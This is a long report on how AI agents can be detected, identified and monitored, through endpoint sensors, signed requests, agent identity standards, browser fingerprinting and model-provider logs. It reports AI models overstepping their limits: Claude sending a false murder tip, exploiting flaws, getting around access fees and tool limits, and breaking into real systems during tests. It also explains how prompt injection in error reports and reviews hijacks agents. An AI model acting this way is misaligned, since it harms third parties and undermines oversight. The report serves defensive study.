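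The logs showed activity that an inventory of installed software would miss. Agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands. They also connected to more than 300 servers through the Model Context Protocol, the standard that linked agents to Sentry in the Agentjacking attack, and most of these servers had only one or two users each. The team could also look for unusual access to secrets. Agents routinely read configuration files containing passwords, but 20 such reads in an hour on a machine that normally has four a day would be worth investigating, especially if the files were outside the current project.

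Agent programs can also export their records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs, measurements and traces to a monitoring system. Zheng and colleagues note that an OpenTelemetry working group is developing common conventions for generative AI. Common conventions make records from different products easier to compare, but each record still depends on what the agent program reports.

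Records of this kind can include the user's prompt, the tool call the model requested and the user's approval, none of which the operating system identifies as such. The kernel can record that a shell started, but not whether the developer read and approved the command or had told the agent to stop asking for approval. Elastic chose not to log prompts, model responses or file contents, partly to reassure its engineers, so its logs would reveal a prompt injection only through the agent's actions.

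The main weakness of agent logs is that they come from the software under suspicion. Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* prefers EDR for this reason, as an independent source of evidence. Elastic acknowledges that a developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks or edit the script. It is suspicious if a machine's agent logs stop while the machine stays active, but a defender can notice this only if they can already tell that the machine is active.

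### What Microsoft Defender finds

Microsoft Defender combines several of these methods in a product that many companies already have. In June 2026 Shteinberg announced a preview that finds more than 20 types of local agent, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so if one person runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, the inventory shows a single agent.

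Each entry lists the agent's version, process and user, any Model Context Protocol servers it connects to, and whether it approves its own actions. Defender also maps what the agent could reach. In Shteinberg's example, ChatGPT's desktop app has no cloud permissions of its own, but it can reach stored data and an encryption key through the user's Amazon account. The map helps a security team decide which agents to worry about before an incident.

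Discovery works only for supported agents, so a newly written agent would probably not appear under its own name. Microsoft says the computer must also be enrolled in Defender for Endpoint, have the right licence and use Defender as its active antivirus program. Shteinberg's announcement includes Macs, but the preview documentation covers only Windows.

Microsoft Defender doesn't raise an alert when it finds an agent. A separate feature, runtime protection, uses hooks to inspect the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool's response. Microsoft gives the example of a documentation page with hidden text that tells an agent to send a file of secrets to an outside address. Defender would find the instruction in the tool's response and block the action before any data left the device. In audit mode, it would raise an alert but let the agent continue. Microsoft gives no detection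 rate with the example.

Some agents have no suitable hooks. Appel, who writes about Microsoft's security products, says Defender can inspect the traffic between the agent and the model for OpenClaw and a few others. This doesn't work for programs that accept only a particular encryption certificate or that use HTTP/3, a newer web protocol.

### Agentjacking in three sets of records

The Hacker News (2026) sets out the steps of the Agentjacking attack. On a Linux laptop with EDR, AgentSight and a full set of hooks, a version of the attack that stole credentials would probably leave records like these:

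| Step | EDR | AgentSight's probes | Agent hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for a fix | Nothing new | The request, in text sent to the model | The prompt |
| The agent fetches the false report | Perhaps a connection to Sentry | The report's text, when the agent sends it to the model | The tool call and the report |
| The model chooses a command | Nothing | The command, in the model's reply | The command, before it runs |
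| The agent runs the command | A chain from agent to shell to package, under the developer's account | The same chain, with arguments that match the reply | The command and its result |
| The package collects credentials | An alert, if it opens a protected store | The files it opens | Nothing |
| The package sends them out | A connection to a server | The same connection, linked to the agent by lineage | Nothing |

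The hooks give the best record of how the attack began, but they don't capture what the package does once it is running, because the package doesn't report to the agent. EDR captures that activity but not how the attack began. An investigator needs both records to connect the false report to the theft, and AgentSight's joined record comes closest to providing them in one place.

Even sensors on the device would miss part of some thefts. Tenet's list of exposed secrets includes environment variables, which are settings that a process normally inherits from its parent. A package can read cloud keys stored in these variables without opening a file, so the outgoing connection may be the only trace of the theft.

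Tenet says that no existing control detects the attack, but even if no EDR rule flagged it, an investigator could later find the record of the package starting. Blocking the attack in time is harder. Defender inspects tool responses at the right moment, but it would have to tell the false report from a genuine one. Instructing the agent to be careful is no substitute, since The Next Web reports that agents ran the code even when told to ignore untrusted data.

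### Who has to agree

All of these sensors need permission from someone with authority over the device or the agent, though not always the same person:

| Sensor | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| EDR, including Defender | The organisation that manages the device, or the owner of a personal one. Employers may also have to inform or consult staff. |
| AgentSight or Agent-Warden | Whoever has administrator rights on the Linux machine. AgentSight also copies conversations, so privacy law may require the user's consent. |
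| Hooks and agent logs | The user, or the organisation that controls the device or the agent account. The agent's maker must also offer them. |

An employer that controls the agent account can monitor some machines it doesn't manage. Elastic had no device management for its Linux workstations, so it used its company Cursor account to send them the hooks, and the script installed itself the first time a hook fired. Cursor doesn't deliver these hooks if an employee signs in with a personal account. Before the rollout, Elastic told staff what it would collect and who could see it.

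Device sensors require a managed machine or an owner who agrees to them, so they are not an option for Sentry or for most websites that a stranger's agent visits.

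## Signed requests and agent identity

A website can't install a sensor on a stranger's laptop, but it could identify an agent without inspecting the machine if the agent attached a cryptographic signature to each request. The website would use the signature to check where the request came from before deciding what to allow. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google are designing a way to do this through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Specialists in digital identity are working on related schemes.

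*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why the methods websites currently use to recognise automated visitors fall short. A program names itself in the User-Agent header, which any other program can copy. An IP address is harder to fake, but many agents run on rented cloud machines, so the address may identify the cloud company rather than the agent's operator. An agent could share a secret with each website it visits, but nobody could arrange that with every website on the web.

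Website owners also have a commercial reason to identify agents. Lee, writing for Cloudflare in *The age of agents*, says that owners often want to admit agents that plan trips, order food or make purchases, while keeping out bots that test stolen credit cards. The problem is real, although Cloudflare sells tools for filtering bots and so stands to gain from a new way of sorting them.

### One signed request

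The scheme, Web Bot Auth, relies on a key pair. The agent's operator keeps a private key, which makes signatures, and publishes a public key, which anyone can use to check them. Suppose a travel assistant wants to see the rooms on a booking site. It might send this:

```
GET /rooms HTTP/1.1
Host: booking.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://travel.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
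   "signature-agent";key="sig");created=1790000000;
   expires=1790000300;keyid="pQ7x...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:mK3v...:
```

The process has five steps:

1. **Publishing the key.** The assistant's operator puts its public key in a directory at a fixed location on its own website, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
2. **Choosing what to sign.** `Signature-Input` lists the signed components. Here they are the method (`GET`), the booking site's domain (`@authority`), the path (`/rooms`) and the `Signature-Agent` header. It also gives the times at which the signature begins and expires, an identifier computed from the public key, and a tag for Web Bot Auth.
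3. **Signing.** The agent program arranges all of this in a standard text, signs the text with the private key and puts the result in `Signature`.
4. **Finding the key.** The booking site reads the operator's address in `Signature-Agent`, fetches the directory over an encrypted connection and picks the key with the matching identifier. It can keep a copy for later requests.
5. **Verifying.** The booking site rebuilds the text from the request it received, then checks the signature and the expiry time. If anyone has changed a signed component on the way, the check fails.

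The booking site has to look up the key under the address given in the request. If it accepted any key it had stored, a spammer could sign a request with their own key, give Google's address and pass for Google.

An agent must sign the `Signature-Agent` header and either the website's domain or the full address of the page. The rest of the list is optional. If an agent signs only the domain and the header, anyone who copies the signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The signature above lasts five minutes, and Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. Signing the method and path as well limits the requests a copied signature can be used for. The contents of a submitted form are still unprotected unless the agent also signs a digest of them.

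The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is behind schedule. The IETF's *WG Action* (2025) announced the group in October 2025 and set April 2026 as the date for submitting finished specifications for approval. The document by Meunier and Major became a working-group draft only on 1 September 2026 and may change before it becomes a standard.

### Who signs and who checks

Some companies already sign agents' requests or check the signatures, although the standard isn't finished. Cloudflare checks signatures for websites that use it, and in 2025 it announced that it would recognise agents from four outside services: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that Google signs some requests from Google-Agent, which visits websites for users. Google's *Changelog* dates that documentation to May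 2026. The security vendor CHEQ reports that Amazon's browser service for agents also supports signing, and that Shopify gives signed agents higher rate limits.

Under Cloudflare's policy, the signature comes from the infrastructure or remote browser that the agent uses. This suits agents that work in the cloud. Goose can run on the user's own computer, and a request it sends directly from there would presumably lack the remote browser's signature.

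The working group's charter also covers only websites meant for people and excludes interfaces meant for software. The coding agents in the Agentjacking attack fetched their error reports from Sentry through such an interface. Similar signatures could probably work there, but the group isn't writing a standard for that use.

Some IETF participants doubt that the scheme will do much good. At a meeting in November 2025, Alissa Cooper called identity a poor proxy for judging a bot's behaviour, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). This is the most important objection for hijacked agents. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a Consumer Reports bot that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see, which is hard to do if the bot has to announce itself. He also feared that the main effect would be a fast lane for well-resourced providers. This is plausible, since an operator that wants Cloudflare's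 recognition has to apply and follow its policy. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to admit wanted bots without tying each request to a particular sender.

### The company, the running agent and the user

Suppose Alice asks the travel assistant to book a room. The booking site's owner may want to know which company operates the assistant, which running copy of it sent the request, and whether Alice authorised a booking.

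Web Bot Auth mainly identifies the company that runs an agent, or at least a web address that the company controls. The company can use different keys and directories for different agents. Meunier and Major caution against keys tied to individual people, because websites could use them for tracking. The working group's charter leaves out authenticating the user.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) identifies the running copy of an agent using workload identity, which companies use to tell apart the many programs in their own systems. SPIFFE, a widely used framework for this, gives each program an identifier such as `spiffe://travel.example/assistant/1042`. A provisioning service checks what the program is and where it is running, sometimes with hardware-backed evidence, then issues a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a key.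 The service replaces the credential automatically. The agent proves that it holds the key when it opens a connection or by signing individual requests.

Another IETF working group, WIMSE, is writing standards for workload identity across several systems. According to IETF minutes from July 2026, its core documents were near or in final review by the group, and several authors hoped to finish by the November meeting. WIMSE's method of signing web requests doesn't match Web Bot Auth's, so a website might have to support both. The minutes also describe a problem with teams of agents. A lead agent may start helper agents that use its credentials. If a helper reads a malicious page and misbehaves, the website sees only the lead agent's identity.

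Kasselman and colleagues link the request to Alice through OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another service. The assistant sends Alice to the booking site's authorisation server, where she signs in without revealing her password to the assistant and approves specific access, such as making a booking. The server returns a code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token after proving its own identity. The assistant then presents the token with its requests. One field in the token (`client_id`) identifies the assistant and another (`sub`) identifies Alice, so the booking site can tell them apart.

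Signed requests that identify the agent would improve on what many people do now. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes users commonly giving agents their own passwords and other credentials, so a service can't tell whether the user or the agent acted.

Companies can use OAuth and SPIFFE today, but the common rules for applying them to agents are unfinished. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, published by an association of identity professionals, argues that agents suffer from "an assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards. In June, Yaron Sheffer backed the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues but found it more like a "shopping list of standards", with an unclear relationship between OAuth and WIMSE (IETF, 2026). The WIMSE group adopted the proposal in September, and a working-group draft has replaced the earlier version.

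NIST's agent identity project is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed to demonstrate how organisations could apply these standards. It drew more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). By mid-November NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had released a summary of the comments, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed a draft project description as future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the centre's new term for AI.) The first phase covers only agents within organisations. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, although websites most need help with those agents.

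### A hijacked agent with a valid key

Suppose the travel assistant follows hidden instructions in a hotel review and books ten nonrefundable rooms at a hotel the attacker owns. The booking is fraudulent but passes every identity check. The company's signature is valid because the assistant still holds the signing key. The workload credential correctly identifies the running copy, and the access token correctly names Alice and permits bookings.

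A valid signature proves where a request came from, but not why the agent sent it. Meunier and Major write that it shows that someone with a published key signed the message, but not who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An agent could add a signed header stating its intent, but a hijacked agent could sign a false statement just as easily.

Keeping the key away from the model doesn't solve this either. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving a language model access to the agent's credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them. The rule is sensible, but an injection can still change which action the model chooses, and the program around the model will use the credentials to carry that action out. Hardy's compiler similarly used its own permission to overwrite the billing file.

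Supporters' best reply is probably that agent identity allows narrower permissions. In the Ghostjacking attack, an agent that was reviewing firewall logs changed a company's DNS records. A token that only allowed it to read logs would have stopped the change. A similar token for reading Sentry's error reports wouldn't have stopped Agentjacking, because the malicious command ran on the developer's laptop and needed no token from Sentry. Alice's assistant does need permission to book rooms, but the booking site could limit its token to one room below a certain price. The assistant might still book a room in the attacker's hotel, but it couldn't book several. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that supports detailed permissions of this kind.

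Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to set those limits by turning the user's task into a list of permissions, but they leave the method open. If the agent makes its plan after reading the malicious review, the attacker can influence which permissions it requests. On the WIMSE mailing list, Songbo Bu (2026) argues for separating the planner from the component that uses the credentials. That component could then enforce a narrower policy even if an injection altered the plan. This would help as long as the policy came from a source the attacker couldn't influence.

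The authorisation server could also ask Alice to confirm the booking on her phone, outside the agent's control. This could work well for a rare and expensive purchase, but NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them automatically.

**Short credential lifetimes** help mainly against theft. If a malicious package copies a credential that expires in five minutes, the thief has at most five minutes to use it. A hijacked agent already has its credential and may be able to renew it for as long as the hijack lasts. It would probably pass the checks before renewal, because the attacker has changed the text the agent reads and not the program itself. The agent could also book ten rooms in seconds, before the first credential expires.

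**Revocation** can stop a hijacked agent once somebody has noticed the hijack. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the Shared Signals Framework, which lets one service warn others that a session has become risky. The others should then end the session or reduce the agent's access. Web Bot Auth has no revocation mechanism. An operator can remove a key from its directory, but websites may keep accepting the key until their stored copies expire, which takes up to a day with the settings in Meunier and Major's sample directory. If all of a company's agents share the key, removing it also cuts off the agents that weren't hijacked. Giving each running copy its own credential is much better here because the company can cancel only the hijacked copy's credential.

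Signed identity also makes it possible to trace a request to someone accountable. Kasselman and colleagues would require tamper-evident logs that record at least the agent, the user, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time. With these, the booking site would have more than an unfamiliar IP address to go on. It could contact the assistant's operator, which might find the malicious review in the session's transcript.

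But the audit trail identifies Alice and the company, not the attacker, who only wrote a review. Alice may also struggle to prove that she asked for one room. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) notes that existing audit systems don't consistently record delegation or what the user intended. A log that names Alice as the authorising user could count against her in a dispute over the bill.

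### Agents that never sign

An attacker who builds an agent to abuse websites has little reason to sign its requests. A hijacked agent that normally signs its requests can still send unsigned ones if it can run commands on a laptop, by starting an ordinary download program.

Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is automated, human or hiding something. A website may refuse unsigned requests, but it would then turn away people with ordinary browsers. It could instead require signatures only for some services, such as a higher rate limit, which gives honest operators a reason to sign. Websites need other methods, such as fingerprinting, to find agents that do not sign their requests.

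Signing also makes honest agents easier to block. Cloudflare always gives its own signed browser service a bot score of 1, the score for traffic it is sure is automated, so a website that blocks all bots can easily block it. An operator with a bad reputation, however, can abandon its address and start again with a new one. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

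### Keys on personal computers

An agent's key is difficult to store safely on a personal computer. If a company put the same private key in every copy of its agent, any user could extract it and sign as the company. Giving each copy its own key would avoid this, but websites could use a long-lived key to track a household across the web. The company could instead keep the key on its own server and sign requests there, but it might then learn which sites its users' agents visit.

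NIST reports that people often leave API keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A local agent with its user's permissions can read many of these files, and so can a malicious package the agent installs. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping private keys in a security chip where one is available. This makes a key much harder to copy, but a hijacked agent may still be able to get the chip to sign a request.

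Many local agents have no identity of their own. They run under the user's account and may use the user's passwords, so on websites their activity looks like the user's. If Alice gives her assistant her password, the booking site can identify only Alice's account, and its operator has to judge from the account's behaviour whether Alice is using it. NIST says businesses have little or no control over the identity of consumers' agents and may struggle to tell them from people. FIDO, a standards body for sign-in methods, is looking at ways to give agents their own authenticators tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as early. NIST also thinks people will keep sharing their credentials unless the secure method is the easy one.

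## Watching from websites and model providers

A booking site that has to judge Alice's agent by its behaviour has plenty to examine, because the agent must use the site's pages to book a room. The agent also has to send text to a language model, usually on a company's servers. The website and the model provider can each log their own exchanges with the agent without asking to install anything on Alice's laptop, and an attacker who takes over the laptop can't alter those logs.

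### What a web page can record

A web page can run a script in the visitor's browser to collect a fingerprint, a set of details that helps tell visitors apart. Browser fingerprints cover software and hardware, such as screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores. Behavioural fingerprints cover how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested both kinds on seven browsing agents, which work through a web browser. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, putting keyboards in a shopping cart and replying to a forum thread. Each agent made 1,000 visits, and 56 students made another 546 from their own computers. Every visitor had a private copy of the site, so the researchers knew who had made each visit.

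They turned each visit into 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones, then trained a classifier, also called FP-Agent, to sort visits into eight classes, one for each of the seven agents and one for people. The classifier uses XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers trained it on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. In a harder test, they trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third.

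| Features | F1 on familiar tasks | F1 on an unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour only | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

When the classifier used only browser features, it identified the students and four of the seven agents correctly. Its mistakes all involved the three agents that run on the user's own machine: OpenAI's Atlas browser, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome. On the researchers' Mac, these three had the same fingerprint. Every Atlas visit came from that Mac, so the classifier labelled visits from the other two as Atlas when they had that fingerprint.

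The result for the students is less impressive than it looks because they used their own computers, whose fingerprints were very unlikely to match those of the researchers' machines. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may well share fingerprints in practice. If Alice runs Claude in her own copy of Chrome, the booking site will probably get much the same browser fingerprint whether she or Claude is controlling the browser.

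### How agents type, scroll and click

Behaviour gave much clearer differences, especially in typing:

| Visitor | Where it runs | How it fills in a text box | Average gap between keys | Average time a key is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | User's computer | Pastes | None | None |
| Comet | User's computer | Pastes | None | 3 ms, for a shortcut on Windows |
| Claude for Chrome | User's computer | Sets the text directly, but types if told to | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
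| Browser Use | User's computer | Types | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Skyvern | User's computer | Inserts most of a long text, then types the last 20 characters | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
| ChatGPT Agent | Cloud | Pastes with Ctrl+V | None | 66.6 ms |
| Manus | Cloud | Types | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Students | Own computers | Mostly type | 120.4 ms | 97.5 ms |

The students were slower than any agent and far less regular. The gaps between their keystrokes had a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than one millisecond for every agent that typed. The students often pressed a key before releasing the previous one. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when it reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Skyvern repeatedly typed a phrase, deleted it and typed another with the same meaning, perhaps because it was trying several suggestions from its language model.

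Agents also scroll in jumps. Skyvern and Manus often moved straight to the item they wanted, probably because they read the page's code and knew where it was. Others moved down in short steps, which suits an agent that works from screenshots and needs a new one after each step. The students scrolled for longer and with more variation than most agents, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than the students.

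Mouse movement was perhaps the simplest clue. When a person moves a mouse, the browser reports a stream of positions along a slightly curved path. All seven agents clicked the target without moving the pointer along a path to it.

### Would the near-perfect score last?

FP-Agent's score would probably fall on a real website. The drop on unfamiliar tasks shows that the classifier had partly learned how each agent handles particular forms. It could also only label a visitor as a person or one of the seven agents, so it would mislabel any other agent. A website owner could add new agents to the classifier by collecting more visits, but would have to keep doing so as products change.

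The classifier also takes time. When it used only behaviour, its performance levelled off after about three minutes, by which time most of the agents had finished their tasks. Adding browser features cut this to about one minute, which would often be fast enough to stop a purchase, but not a quick message or a single deletion.

The false-positive rate is a bigger uncertainty. The test set contained only about 109 visits by students. Even if the classifier made no mistakes on those, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7%, by a standard statistical calculation. At that rate, a website with 100,000 human visitors a day might mistake 2,700 of them for agents. Students on laptops are also easy to tell apart from agents. People on phones have no mouse, password managers fill in forms without keystrokes, and some disabled people control their browsers with software that may look automated.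 The classifier relied most on whether a visitor pasted text, which many people do.

Agents could also become harder to recognise. Browser Use and Skyvern are open source, so anyone can add irregular typing and curved mouse paths. An attacker who hijacks somebody else's agent has less control, because they supply text rather than rewrite the program. That text can still change some of these signals. When the researchers prompted agents to type instead of paste, Claude switched to keystrokes, but the other agents kept their usual methods.

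Wang and colleagues compared FP-Agent with the AI-blocking features in Cloudflare's free plan. FP-Agent recognised all seven agents, while Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but their agents still finished the tasks.

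This comparison favors FP-Agent, which had trained on about 800 visits by each of these agents to the same site. Cloudflare's free features hadn't trained on those visits, and its paid products may do better. The result still suggests that a small website can't rely on a free plan to detect browsing agents. Signatures won't solve this yet, because Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern don't take part in Web Bot Auth.

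### Six agents and nine protected websites

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of defences by asking six agents to fill in a form on nine protected websites. The defences included a robots.txt file, which is a request for bots to stay away; CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles or checks meant to admit only people; and Anubis, which makes a visitor's computer do a calculation before giving it access. Two sites combined several defences.

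OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got into every site when they used the model Sonnet 4.5. Prosopo's CAPTCHA stopped Crawl4AI and BrowserUse, and Skyvern timed out on it. ChatGPT Agent solved that CAPTCHA but got stuck on Turnstile, Cloudflare's CAPTCHA alternative. Newer models have since come out, so these defences would probably do no better today.

Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode let through even simple download programs that openly identified themselves. Fayolle and colleagues, who ran their tests from university addresses, concluded that it blocks only traffic from known data centres. An agent on a home laptop would avoid the block for the same reason. Some cloud agents can avoid it too. Skyvern and the cloud version of BrowserUse sent their traffic through residential proxies, which make requests appear to come from household connections.

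Although the agents got past many of the defences, their fingerprints were distinctive. A random forest identified the tool behind 99.3% of visits when it used IP addresses, TLS fingerprints and browser details together. Using only one of these, it identified 93.1% from browser details, 59.6% from IP addresses and 45.4% from TLS fingerprints. TLS fingerprints worked poorly because agents on the researchers' machines often had the same JA4 code as a person using Chrome there.

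Stealth settings, meant to make agents look human, sometimes made them easier to recognise. Crawl4AI's stealth mode reported a non-standard value for the browser's notification permission. BrowserUse's stealth mode connected from data-centre IP addresses with bad reputations, although its ordinary cloud mode used residential ones.

Browser details worked better in this study than in FP-Agent, perhaps because Fayolle and colleagues' script also recorded which permissions each browser granted. But their human visitors were the researchers themselves, using Chrome and Firefox on two Linux machines. That is a useful control for the local agents, which ran on the same machines, but it provides little evidence of how many ordinary visitors the classifier would mistake for agents.

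### Guessing the model

A website can sometimes also infer which language model is driving an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) connected 14 models to the same browsing program and had them answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. A script recorded each model's clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, and their timing. An XGBoost classifier achieved an F1 score of 96% for the model that was easiest to recognise. On each of the four sets of tasks, it scored above 70% for most models, compared with about 7% for guessing.

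Timing was the most useful clue. Random delays made the classifier perform much worse, but it largely recovered when the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions. Switching to a different browsing program left it little better than guessing, and training on both programs brought the average back to between 74% and 81%. The classifier had more trouble noticing models missing from its training data. Its score for telling them apart from familiar models was above 0.60 in most cases, where guessing scores 0.50 and perfect separation scores 1.

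A website owner could use this to investigate a wave of similar visits, but Lugoloobi and colleagues mainly present it as a danger. A malicious website could identify the visiting model, then choose the attack that works best against it.

### Hijacked agents look like loyal ones

These methods can distinguish an agent from a person, one product from another or, under good conditions, one model from another. They don't show whether an agent has been hijacked or is still following its user's instructions, and none of the three studies had a category for hijacked agents. A hidden instruction in a hotel review changes what Alice's assistant books, but not its program, browser or model, so it will paste her name and jump to the payment button in the same way whether it is booking one room or ten.

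Recognising an agent may still help the booking site. If Alice has always booked by hand and her account suddenly orders ten nonrefundable rooms in a session that looks like Comet, the site has good reason to phone her before accepting the payment. A session that looks like Comet is a much weaker reason to phone a travel agent who books through Comet every day.

The site could also have trouble separating Alice's activity from the agent's within a session. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension and can use the cookies that keep Alice signed in. She might search for a hotel herself, ask Claude to fill in the form and then correct the dates. In the FP-Agent tests, each session was run entirely by a person or by an agent, so the results don't show how well the method handles mixed sessions.

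Page scripts miss any agent that doesn't open a page. The coding agents in the Agentjacking attack, for example, gave Sentry no typing or mouse movements to observe.

### What the model provider receives

The model provider receives the text that led the agent to act. The harness resends the conversation at each step, so a single request late in a session can contain most of the session's history, including the user's messages and the results of earlier tool calls.

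SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes an accident in August involving a decoy server that imitated a language model service. Someone found the decoy and added it to a scheme offering "free" access to models, and a real coding agent connected. The agent sent the decoy its session history, output from the user's file system, the folders it was working in and a list of its local tools. The decoy didn't tell the agent to run anything, but a criminal in the same position could have, hijacking the agent without hiding any instructions on a web page.

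An honest provider can use the same information for defence. In Agentjacking, it could compare the developer's request with the false error report and the command the model chose. It could also compare sessions from many customers. Tenet's test code ran at many organisations, and each employer might have noticed at most one unfamiliar package. A provider that served several of them could have noticed similar reports leading to the same package across accounts, which no employer or website has enough data to do.

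The provider is also well placed to stop an attack, because the model chooses each action before the harness carries it out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier used in the company's own tests. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, then ends the task and alerts a person.

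A model provider can detect suspicious agent activity more easily in a test than in ordinary use. Internet access is suspicious in a test environment that should have none, but customers' agents use the internet all day. A provider would need a narrower rule for customers, and a false alarm would interrupt their work. Reading customers' prompts also reduces their privacy.

Other gaps would remain even if the provider could read everything it receives:

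- **Events on the device.** The provider learns what a command did only from the result that the harness sends back, so it would miss a package that copies cloud keys in the background.
- **The user's real wishes.** The provider has Alice's written request, but not what she meant by it or what she agreed with her employer. A request to test a company's defences may come from its security team or from a burglar with a good cover story.
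- **Other parts of the attack.** An attacker can use several providers or accounts, so that each provider receives only a few harmless-looking steps.

### How long detection took when Anthropic ran the agent

Some of the best evidence on speed comes from incidents where Anthropic itself ran the agent. Anthropic had the prompts and transcripts and knew what task it had set, so it was in a better position than a provider watching a customer.

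On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one of the pages was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form as though it might have information about a killing. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

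The site had already marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, so it avoided most of the harm without knowing that an AI model had written the tip. Anthropic, which could have known, took almost twelve weeks to tell anyone outside the company. It may have found the incident earlier and spent part of that time investigating, but a victim would still have had to wait the full period for a warning.

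Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the call to Philadelphia, covers a wider range of these incidents. Sometimes Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Other times it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Anthropic considers the effects minimal and says it notified each government agency involved. Nobody had hijacked Claude in these cases. According to Fortune, Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

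A more serious set of incidents took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July.

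That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. The company had held the evidence for about seven months without knowing which transcript to read.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. This shows that a provider can search hundreds of millions of records after the fact, if it has kept them and knows what to look for. The method would be less efficient for customers' agents, because web addresses appear in a large share of their sessions. A search for hijacking would need a better first filter.

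### Agents that borrow someone else's model

Provider monitoring works only if the agent uses a provider that watches how its models are used. In October 2026 the security company Symantec reported an attack agent designed to avoid such monitoring. Symantec captured the agent's instructions with a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). The attackers had built their own agent rather than hijacking a user's, and they were running it by stealing access to other people's language models, which security researchers call LLMjacking.

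The agent sent the decoy its complete prompt and about 74 tool definitions. The prompt instructed the model to scan for targets, exploit common web software, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. The decoy didn't run any of the tools, so Symantec learned what the agent was for but not how well it worked.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) lists the agent's targets, which include model servers that their owners left open to the internet, gateways to companies' paid AI accounts and hastily built test systems. Many of these accept requests in the same format, so one scanner can find them all. The victim pays for the computing, and the attacker stays anonymous and avoids having a provider close their account.

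How much a provider can see depends on what the attacker has stolen:

- **An open model on someone's own server.** The company that made the model receives nothing. The server's owner could read the prompts if the server logs them, but an owner who left it open to strangers probably isn't checking.
- **A stolen key or an exposed gateway to a paid account.** The provider receives the prompts, but they arrive under the victim's name. Closing the account cuts off the victim as well, and the attacker can move to another key.

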